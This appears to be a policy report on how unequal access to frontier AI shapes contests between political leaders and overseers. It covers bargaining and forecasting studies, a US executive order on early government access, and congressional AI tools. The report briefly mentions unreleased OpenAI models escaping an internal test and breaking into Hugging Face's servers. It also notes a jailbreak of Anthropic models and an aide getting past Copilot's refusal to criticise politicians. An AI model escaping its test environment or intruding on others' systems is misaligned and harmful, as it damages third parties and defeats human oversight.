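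The people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 as the even point, and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that chance could easily produce. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction, but it is very unlikely to have missed a widespread sense of having been cheated.

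Anthropic could see the gap only by running the same market four times, but a legislature negotiates each budget once. If its AI got it terms an eighth worse than a better model would have, the legislature couldn't tell from the result and would have no obvious reason to ask for a better model. Overseers are also likely to face a difference like the one between Opus and Haiku. Both models came from the same company and the same generation, so the losing side was like an office that had bought the cheap plan.

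The size of the effect may not carry over to political bargains, which cover many issues at once, between people who will deal with each other again and who approve the terms themselves. The agents in the experiment had full authority to settle, and haggling over something like a used bike concerns only the price. Anthropic was also testing its own models on its own staff, and it warns that the price effect could be exaggerated if Opus agents picked better opportunities as well as bargaining better.

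### Advice to people who make the decision

The best-known trial of AI advice to decision-makers suggests that whether they follow the advice matters more than the advice itself. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya and gave half of them a business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which they used over WhatsApp. The trial ran from May to November 2023. The researchers write in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool.

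The trial found no detectable benefit on average because two opposite effects cancelled out. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by just over 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, or nearly 10% worse in the researchers' later summary, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026). Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they picked different suggestions and carried them out differently. The weaker owners tended to follow generic or misleading advice.

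These figures come from comparing subgroups, which is weaker evidence than comparing the whole sample. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and a newer one might give struggling users fewer bad suggestions to choose from. Still, the trial suggests that giving both sides the same adviser may not make them equal, because GPT-4 widened the gap between people who could judge its advice and people who could not. In politics, leaders may not be the better judges. A committee clerk who has read transport contracts for twenty years may get more from a model than a minister appointed last month, and a new legislator with two junior researchers may do worse with a model than without one.

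In a larger trial, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for trial courts, and randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups. One group got the assistant and training in how to use it, another got the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. When a judge typed a question, JudgeGPT searched 128,292 rulings and 943 laws for the ten most relevant passages, then wrote an answer with citations (The Decoder, *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*). Only about a quarter of the judges had used a large language model before.

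Judges who received specific training along with the assistant were more likely to use it, and the trained judges resolved more cases. The Decoder reports a return of $38.50 for every dollar invested. This trial comes closest to testing an overseer, but clearing a backlog takes different skills from detecting a ministry's misleading evidence, and no government adviser opposed these judges. Faster rulings could still be useful against a government that benefits from slow lawsuits.

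The lesson about training also appears in business. Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* summarises an experiment by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning on 515 startups. Firms gained when they learned where to reorganise their work around AI, but access to the tools alone was not enough. A legislature that buys subscriptions without changing its procedures would probably gain little from them.

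### Forecasting

Researchers can score forecasting more cleanly than any other part of strategic advice, and AI has improved at it quickly. Metaculus, a platform that scores people's predictions for accuracy, ran a tournament from January to April 2026 in which 173 AI bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus combined the best bots' forecasts into one team forecast and the professionals' forecasts into another.

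The bot team scored 1.25 points below the professionals, with a margin of error from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind. The professionals' lead was no longer statistically significant, though nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Bots then started beating the public. Humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the summer cup, which ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that all the questions resolve within four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works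 with one of the AI companies involved, also treats such results as exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head tests.

Overseers such as opposition parties could afford to build a strong forecasting bot. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in the summer tournament in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat the entries of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in the spring tournament, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. By comparison, a forecast from a team of top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week.

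A plain chatbot subscription would not be enough, however. Metaculus also enters simple bots, which give an off-the-shelf model a standard prompt and some news articles. In the spring tournament, none of these reached the top ten for the first time. In the spring cup, one that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind the specialised systems. This gap can open between two offices that use the same model if only one has somebody who can build a specialised system around it.

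Spending more on extra bots also stopped helping fairly soon. When Metaculus pooled bots into teams, those of two to ten did somewhat better than the best bot alone, but those of thirty or more did worse because the extra members were weaker forecasters.

Private data could restore a leader's advantage. The British startup Mantic feeds its system paywalled datasets that ordinary models cannot easily reach, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic has worked for the British government. A ministry's unpublished figures would give a leader an even greater advantage. But some specialised forecasts are free to read. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the probabilities and reasoning of Mantic and two rival systems beside those of human experts.

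Advising is also different from predicting. The tournaments test predictions of whether something will happen, but a leader wants to know what will happen *if* she does something. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI had since improved on these questions but still fell short of the best human forecasters.

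An accurate conditional forecast can still lead to bad advice. Suppose an AI correctly estimates that ministers who refuse to release a memo resign 40% of the time. Refusing may cause resignations, or the ministers who refuse may be the ones whose memos are damaging, in which case releasing the memo would have gone no better. A leader whose model wins forecasting tournaments could therefore be much better than parliament at predicting next month's events but only slightly better at deciding how to respond.

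### Computing budgets

Extra computing power let one model solve more problems in a test by Epoch AI, though the test was in mathematics, not politics. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős that Bloom considered important and hard. Models had to write each answer in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. Epoch gave five models one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

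Epoch then ran Astra again with larger budgets, different set-ups and repeated attempts, and by the end Astra had solved five of the 68 problems at least once. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. Epoch says this result is not a benchmark score, because the budgets and the number of tries varied from problem to problem.

Astra solved its original two problems on all ten attempts that Epoch reports, for less than $300 each time. The three extra solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so none of those runs would have fit within a $300 limit, and Astra solved two of those three problems on only one attempt in three. It solved none of the other 63 problems in 172 attempts. The bigger budget therefore helped only with a few problems that were slightly too hard to solve with the smaller one.

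If political questions behaved similarly, a minister with eleven times the committee's budget would beat it on only a narrow range of questions, and much of the extra money would be wasted. But repeated attempts are useful in mathematics because Lean can identify the correct one, and nothing comparable can check a political plan. The closest political equivalent may be legal research. Finding a loophole in ten thousand pages of statute takes a lot of searching, but a lawyer can check a suggested one in an afternoon. The same is true for an auditor looking for two contradictory invoices in a million, so extra computing power would help some overseers as much as it helps leaders.

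Epoch AI built the test partly because AI companies had disclosed little about how they got their own mathematical results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch published its own costs in dollars. Outsiders who cannot see what a company spent cannot tell whether matching its results would take a better model or a bigger budget.

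### How small advantages add up

These results are in opinion points, dollars and forecasting scores, and nobody knows how to convert those into a leader's chance of beating an overseer who has a worse adviser. Simple arithmetic can still show how much that chance depends on the rules of the contest. The percentages below are invented, and the arithmetic assumes that the result of one contest does not change the odds of another.

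Suppose a leader has the same chance *p* of winning each of 21 contests, such as elections for 21 seats on a regional council, and needs a majority. The probability of winning exactly *k* contests is C(21, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(21 − *k*), where C(21, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* contests the leader wins. Summing this over *k* from 11 to 21 gives the chance of a majority. If the leader instead has to get past five veto points, one after another, the chance is *p*^5.

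| Leader's chance in each contest | Chance of winning a majority of 21 | Chance of passing all 5 veto points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 55% | 68% | 5% |
| 60% | 83% | 8% |
| 75% | 99% | 24% |
| 90% | more than 99.9% | 59% |

Majority contests magnify a small advantage. An adviser that lifts a leader's chance of winning each seat from 50% to 60% makes control of the council likely. Veto points have the opposite effect. A leader with a 60% chance at each of five veto points gets past all of them only about one time in thirteen, and a leader with a 90% chance at each does so only 59% of the time. Requiring several bodies to agree can therefore protect a constitution even when each body is outmatched, provided that the gap is moderate.

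Reformers who worry about unequal advisers might do more by defending a second chamber or a court's power of review than by buying one committee a better model. With the five veto points at 60% each, the leader has a 7.8% chance of passing them all. Giving one overseer AI good enough to lower the leader's chance at that stage to 50% cuts the total to 6.5%, while adding a sixth veto point at 60% cuts it to 4.7%. But veto points obstruct everybody. A law that gave the legislature access to the president's AI system would have to pass the same five stages, and at 60% each it would also fail about 92% of the time.

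Veto points stop only actions that need consent. A president can leave an audit office without a head without anyone's approval, but to respond, the overseers must get a bill through committee, both chambers and perhaps a court. If the leader wins 60% of those contests, the overseers' chance of getting through all four stages is about 3% (0.4⁴). Rules that give inaction consequences, such as a deadline after which a deputy takes over automatically, would put the burden of acting back on the leader.

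Real contests are seldom independent. Suppose the leader's party controls all five veto points half the time, and the leader's opponents control them the other half. If the leader's chance at each point is 90% in the first case and 30% in the second, the average is still 60%, but the chance of passing all five rises from 8% to about 30%. Overseers who all used the same AI model could link the stages in a similar way, since an argument that got past one would probably get past the rest. But correlation lowers the chance of success for a leader who has an advantage in each seat and needs a majority. If a single national mood decided all 21 seats together, a 55% chance of winning each seat would give a 55% chance of a majority, not 68%.

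A count of wins also ignores how much each contest matters. In the Metaculus tournament, the professionals outscored the bot team on 64% of the questions but finished only narrowly ahead, because many of the bots' wins were larger. A leader could lose most disputes with parliament but win a more important one, such as a dispute over emergency powers.

That last win could matter more than the rest, because emergency powers often let a leader bypass the veto points. If a decree needs only one court to uphold it, a leader with a 60% chance in that court has a 60% chance overall, however many chambers and committees the ordinary route involves. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection that veto points provide. A leader who made ten independent attempts at the five-stage route, each with an 8% chance, would succeed at least once about 55% of the time. Drafting a new version of a rejected measure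 used to take an office months. A good AI adviser could do it in a day, so the limits that legislatures and courts place on trying again may matter as much as the number of veto points.

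## The US executive's early access to frontier models in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to give the federal government their most capable models up to 30 days before any other outside organisation. Executive orders direct federal agencies and need no vote in Congress. This one comes closer than any other real arrangement so far to the exclusive access that worries Forethought, because one branch of government gets new models first. The administration says the order is meant for computer security, and its critics have offered no evidence that anyone has used early access to get political advice. But the same models can also give political advice, and only the administration and a few companies have read the detailed rules.

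### From Mythos to the executive order

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had judged too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic shared the model with 50 organisations. When it proposed adding another 70, the White House objected. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. The concern about computing power suggests that the government already expected to use the model regularly as well as test it, and that it preferred delaying other organisations' access to sharing Anthropic's computing power with them.

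In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The Commerce Department then announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Trump still worried about slowing the companies down, and on 21 May he cancelled the signing of a draft order that would have made a 90-day review mandatory, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. The version he signed on 2 June shortened the review to 30 days and made it voluntary.

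### What the order provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury secretary and the directors of two agencies 60 days to build two things. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects military and intelligence networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian bodies defend their networks.

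The first requirement was to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that the director both sets the standard and applies it, and that the public has no definition to check the decisions against.

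They also had to design a voluntary framework for dealing with companies. A company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the two choose those partners together.

The order counts the government's 30 days of early access back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can then have the model before the public does. Anthropic's partners had Mythos from April, and the public got a version with extra guardrails in the second week of June, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that week. If the government had also had the month that the order now allows, it would have been about three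 months ahead of ordinary customers. At the recent pace of progress, the length of task a model can handle grows by about two-thirds in three months, compared with a fifth in one month.

| Body | Its place in the order |
|---|---|
| NSA director | Decides which models are covered |
| Treasury secretary, NSA and CISA directors | Design the classified test and the framework |
| White House chief of staff, national cyber director, president's science adviser, Commerce Department | Advise on the design |
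| "The Federal Government" | Gets covered models up to 30 days early |
| Executive agencies, state and local authorities, operators of hospitals, banks and utilities | May get help obtaining covered models for cyber defence |
| Trusted partners | Get early access after the government, on criteria the order leaves open |
| Congress, the courts, auditors | None |

The order doesn't define which offices count as "the Federal Government" for early access. The term ordinarily includes Congress and the courts, but the order directs only executive agencies and doesn't require them to share a model with anyone who oversees them. It also creates no legal rights, so if an agency refused to give a committee access, the committee could not sue under the order.

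Under the order, testing serves to measure hacking ability, and trusted partners get early access to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The order gives no purpose for the government's own 30 days of access. It mentions "use" requirements but leaves their content to the framework. Whether a White House aide may ask an unreleased model how to handle a hostile committee would therefore depend on a document that the committee cannot read.

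### Export controls and the GPT-5.6 preview

Trump's order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. On 12 June, ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally stop sensitive goods from going abroad, to require Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

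Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, says in its lawsuit, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), that Anthropic had ninety minutes and that no administration had used this export authority to control access to an AI model before. Officials at first gave no details of the security problem, which was later described as a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way to get past a model's safety restrictions. On 26 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to trusted partners that government agencies had chosen. The partners' names and the selection criteria were not published. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after eighteen days.

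Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release about twelve days later.

Both delays were short, and the administration may have had good reasons for them. But they show a second way for the executive to get access to models before its overseers do. The order limits the government's head start over trusted partners to 30 days, but it doesn't limit how long an administration can hold up a release to everyone else, including congressional staff who rely on commercial models. The companies also agreed to the delays before the framework existed, which suggests that the written rules may matter less than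 the threat behind them.

### The framework that only participants can read

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and went through it with companies on 4 August. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House would not publish it and would give the details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The participants include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Smaller companies that the White House did not brief could hardly judge whether to join.

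The order classifies the hacking benchmarks but not the framework. Protect Democracy quotes an unnamed White House official as saying that the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

Overseers also lost a public source of information about what new models can do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, evaluates frontier models and had been publishing some of its findings. In June the White House told it to stop publishing them, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised. Without those findings, a committee that cannot use an unreleased model has to rely on the company's account or an agency's private briefing.

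### The security case for restricted access

The administration's main argument is that a model like Mythos, which finds weaknesses in widely used software, helps attackers as much as defenders. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers can strike before anyone has repaired the software, so a period of restricted access gives defenders a head start. According to the Journal, officials also worried that such models could help people make biological weapons. The government knows things that companies don't, particularly about how foreign intelligence services operate, so the NSA may notice dangers that a company's own testers would miss.

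Some members of Congress support this view. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, endorsed the NSA's role in June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The case grew stronger in July, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senator Jim Banks, another Republican, concluded from the incident that oversight has to reach models that companies have not released, and said so in a letter to the Treasury secretary (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

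Forethought accepts this reasoning too, so the dispute is mainly about who else has early access. The security argument supports delaying the public release of a model with strong hacking abilities. It gives much less reason to keep secret which offices have accounts, or to leave out the legislature and the courts, whose networks also attract hackers. The order lists executive agencies, local utilities and community banks as bodies that should get help with cyber defence, and it could have listed Congress on the same grounds.

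One possible compromise is to release a model with its hacking skills blocked, as Anthropic tried to do with its extra guardrails. Overseers could then use the planning and legal analysis that matter for strategic advice. But the jailbreak in June showed that such guardrails don't block hacking reliably, so officials could reasonably say that they had to restrict the whole model. That argument is about release to the general public, and giving access to a few dozen cleared staff of a congressional committee would pose a much smaller risk.

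### Evidence of political use

A security tester spends the 30 days of early access trying to get the model to break into practice networks, then scores the results. A political adviser would ask it which senators might change their vote on a nomination, or what a committee is likely to do if the administration withholds a document. Both uses require little more than an account and some computing power, so keeping them separate depends on rules and usage logs.

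There is little public evidence that anyone in the administration has used early access for politics, and it is indirect. The White House's concern about its share of Anthropic's computing power suggests use beyond testing, but cyber defence could explain all of it. The order also implies continuing use, because it directs officials to help agencies obtain covered models for defensive work. The White House chief of staff, usually the president's closest political aide, had a say in designing the framework, but only through the national cyber director, and helping to design rules for access does not mean having access. None of this shows that an official asked an unreleased model for political advice, but outsiders would have little chance of knowing if one had, because the companies and agencies hold the logs.

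The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls, the GPT-5.6 preview and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system without a law behind it. It warns that, with no public rules, the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. In another of its examples, a president holds back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The think tank gives no evidence that either has happened. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

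The party-committee example would be hard to carry out as described. A party committee is not critical infrastructure, although it could claim to need help protecting its voter records. Under the order, companies and the government choose partners together, so the AI company would have to agree. It would risk angering the other party if the arrangement became public, and many of its employees would be able to leak it. The think tank responds that AI companies have learned what may happen if they refuse, both from Anthropic's treatment in June and from the Defense Department's separate attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Fear of similar treatment could be enough to make a company comply, but it wouldn't prevent employees from leaking the arrangement.

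A less obvious version seems more plausible, in which a consultancy does real cybersecurity work, qualifies as a trusted partner on its merits, and also advises one party's campaigns. That party could benefit from the newest model without anyone making a corrupt decision, though a published list of partners would let its opponents notice. How much the party would gain is unknown. The persuasion experiments suggest that an advantage is most valuable in the last weeks before a vote, but they compared AI with human persuaders, not a new model with the one released a few months earlier.

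### Requests for the rules, and what Congress can withhold

Members of both parties have asked the administration for more information, but mostly as individuals, who have no power to compel an answer. Budd's June letter asked the administration to let the Commerce Department's testing unit keep publishing. Banks asked in August for a staff briefing within 60 days. On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent nine questions to six senior officials. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks what standards and legal authority are used to restrict a model, which officials decide, and how a company can appeal. These rules are not classified, yet Warner had to ask for them although he is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which handles some of the country's most secret material.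 The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days.

Any reply the senators received did not settle the matter in public. More than two dozen groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen, wrote to Trump on 9 September. They accepted that officials may have to withhold some parts of the framework but argued that Congress needs full access in order to legislate (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

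The coalition wanted to know the framework's standards and how it worked, and the senators also wanted to know its legal basis and which officials were responsible. Neither asked for Congress to use the models. Asking for information is easier to justify than asking for access, and probably the right first step, since Congress can hardly request the same access as the executive until it knows what access the executive has. But this leaves Forethought's rule, under which several independent bodies would hold the same capability, without an obvious advocate in Congress. Senate offices also have their own limits on which AI tools staff may use.

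Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, seeking the framework's text, the participants and the terms of access. It argued that the documents would be useful for only weeks because companies release new models so often. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If a new model appears every few weeks, an administration can defeat this kind of request by delaying until the documents are out of date, even if it eventually loses the case.

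Congress has more leverage over a related programme. The same order created a clearinghouse, which the White House launched in July under the name GOLD EAGLE, where companies and agencies share software weaknesses and coordinate repairs. Companies share this information partly because a 2015 law protects them from liability, and that law was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it. A senior official said at the launch that without an extension the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend the protections to 11 December, while the House passed a spending bill that left the extension out. Legislators could have demanded to see the programme's terms before renewing the law, and they would not have needed AI to do so. The review of new models doesn't depend on that law, and the administration has not named a statute that authorises it.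 Congress therefore has no renewal date to use as leverage over the review and would have to pass a new law.

A bill from 2025 would make federal evaluation compulsory for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that a new definition could take effect only if Congress approved it. Under the order, the NSA director sets the threshold in secret. But the bill would also give the executive even better access, because companies would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request, which is far more than the order calls for.

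The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It describes two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this approach. Its proposals deal mainly with the power to hold back a release, so an administration could obey all of them and still be the first to use each new model.

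### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House body called the Super Intelligence Force, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Clayton is to prepare plans for responding to AI-enabled threats. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The list does not include Congress, but the choice of Clayton may still help legislators a little, because the intelligence committees already question the director of national intelligence. A White House adviser with no other post can more easily refuse to appear.

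The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November and made it the main contact for Clayton's. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that prosecutors should, if asked, notify the department's task force before they open an investigation or bring charges in a case involving AI. Officials who report to the attorney general lead it. The stated aim is coordination, but any federal prosecutor who looked into misuse of early access inside the government might have to tell the administration's appointees first.

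None of this has changed the published terms of early access. Clayton's task force met AI companies on 3 December, but the deadlines it announced come from a separate White House accord and concern the companies' own boards, auditors and controls (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

The November elections may lead to stronger oversight. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities will investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration. In January Democrats will take over committee chairs and gain the subpoena power that the five senators lacked. A committee could demand the framework, the list of trusted partners and the records of which offices used each model. The administration could still claim executive privilege and negotiate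 for months while companies kept sending it new models.

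## The AI tools open to the US Senate, the House and their researchers

If committees in the new Congress obtain the administration's records on early access, their staff will read them with simpler AI tools than some executive agencies have. The House and Senate each run their own computer systems and approve their own AI tools, and each member decides how far their office may use them. In *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026), Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional staff, said that some offices had fully adopted AI, other members had banned it, and many aides had still never logged on to ChatGPT.

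### The Senate's three chatbots

The Senate first let its staff try chatbots in December 2023, for research and evaluation only, according to the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024). FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reports that the Senate created two tiers of approval in October 2025, one for tools that handle non-sensitive data and one for tools that handle official Senate data. In March 2026 the sergeant at arms, who runs the Senate's security and computers, approved Microsoft's Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT as the first tools in the higher tier. Every Senate employee can use Copilot Chat and gets a free licence for one of the other two.

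The approval memo, published in full in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, suggests using Copilot for research, summaries, talking points and briefing material, which make up much of the preparation for a hearing. But Copilot has access only to what a user puts into the conversation, and it cannot search the Senate's drives, folders or email.

The Senate applies the same restriction to every AI platform, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, a September 2026 NPR report published by Montana Public Radio. NPR also found that the sergeant at arms had not authorised any agentic tools, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork. As of June, the Senate had not approved Claude even as a chatbot.

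If an agency answers a Senate committee's request with 40,000 emails, an AI agent with access to the folder could read them all overnight, build a timeline and list the places where a reply seems to be missing. An aide with a chatbot has to load the emails in batches, and guess which ones matter if there isn't time to load them all. The agent would make mistakes, but the aide could check each gap it listed against the original emails.

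### Security and institutional caution

An aide who pastes a document into a chatbot exposes that document, while an agent that can open a shared folder might expose everything in it, including the names of whistleblowers. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a think tank, told NPR that tools that can send data elsewhere are a significant risk for both chambers. A spokesperson for the Senate Rules Committee, which oversees the sergeant at arms, gave a similar reason for the policies, saying they protect constitutionally protected data.

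OpenAI's agents strengthened the case for caution when they broke into Hugging Face. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that people often cannot supervise agents in detail because the agents do so much so quickly (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Senators who heard this would have had good reason to hesitate before giving an agent access to their own files.

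Schuman nevertheless doubts that security is the best explanation for the Senate's slowness, since email and Google documents can also leak. He thinks the sergeant at arms has an incentive to refuse most things, because people will blame that office if a tool causes a breach. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, calls security a pretext, arguing that large companies use these tools with sensitive customer data. His group has an interest in the answer, and the comparison is weak because foreign intelligence services have stronger reasons to attack Congress than a large company.

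Both explanations are probably partly right. The risk to whistleblowers justifies keeping agents out of committee files, but it does not explain why an aide cannot run one on a separate computer that holds only public documents. A Senate staffer told NPR that reviewers were vetting advanced tools for specific uses, but gave no timeline. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, says his office already has an AI staffer called Albert that does research, though he complains about the Senate's "crazy rules". His office did not tell NPR what powers Albert or whether it complies with those rules.

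### The House's wider choice

House staff can use tools from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for specific purposes. A September 2024 policy generally lets them use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information or major decisions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. A manager must approve more ambitious uses, such as drafting a member's talking points. Staff may not put constituents' personal information into a chatbot, make deepfakes, or let AI finalise legislation.

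The House also bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025 and offered them to offices from January 2026. About half were in use by August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen members and aides. Copilot refuses to criticise a party or a politician. This safety restriction could put overseers at a mild disadvantage, because much of an opposition member's work is criticising politicians. An aide can get round it by asking a neutral question or switching to ChatGPT or Claude.

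The House has made oversight an explicit reason for adopting AI. POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules* quotes House rules that call for AI tools "to support effective oversight" by helping to draft and compare legislation. People familiar with House operations told the Post that the House was moving quickly partly to keep up with the executive branch. One Republican aide said his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions.

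Few staff seem to know the rules, and nobody the Post asked could name a case of the House or the Senate disciplining anyone for breaking them. A former senior Republican aide described his office's use of ChatGPT and Claude as "a free-for-all". Another aide loaded years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account, which now keeps a database of the reporters he deals with and what he has pitched to them. So congressional staff probably have better AI tools than the official lists suggest. But unofficial tools are least useful for the confidential records most important to an investigation, because material such as a whistleblower's statement doesn't belong in a personal account.

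In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) told a House subcommittee that every new tool for the House goes through the same security review, however low its risk. Approval often takes more than a year, and some applicants never get a formal answer. At the recent pace of progress, the tasks that AI can handle become eight times longer during a one-year wait. The House loses less of this progress where suppliers can update an approved product without a new review, but Wilson says that even minor updates wait in the same queue. She asked for $500,000 to hire more reviewers and set up a faster route for low-risk tools, and separately proposed a new House office to train staff.

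### The Congressional Research Service trial

The Congressional Research Service, which does confidential research for members and writes summaries of bills, has tested AI more formally than any other part of Congress described here. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the House Administration Committee in summer 2026 that the service had tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year to move to more specialised and confidential models and to employ five data scientists and AI developers.

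FedScoop did not report which models were tested or when. If the two years of testing ended around the hearing, the earliest tests took place in mid-2024. AI models have improved so much since then that a single average combines results from very different systems.

The age of the models cannot fully explain the low success rate, however. Even if each of the six models produced the same number of summaries and every acceptable one came from the newest, that model's success rate would be six times the average, which is still below 18%. A much better model may have come out since, but the service had not found one that it could rely on to write summaries without supervision.

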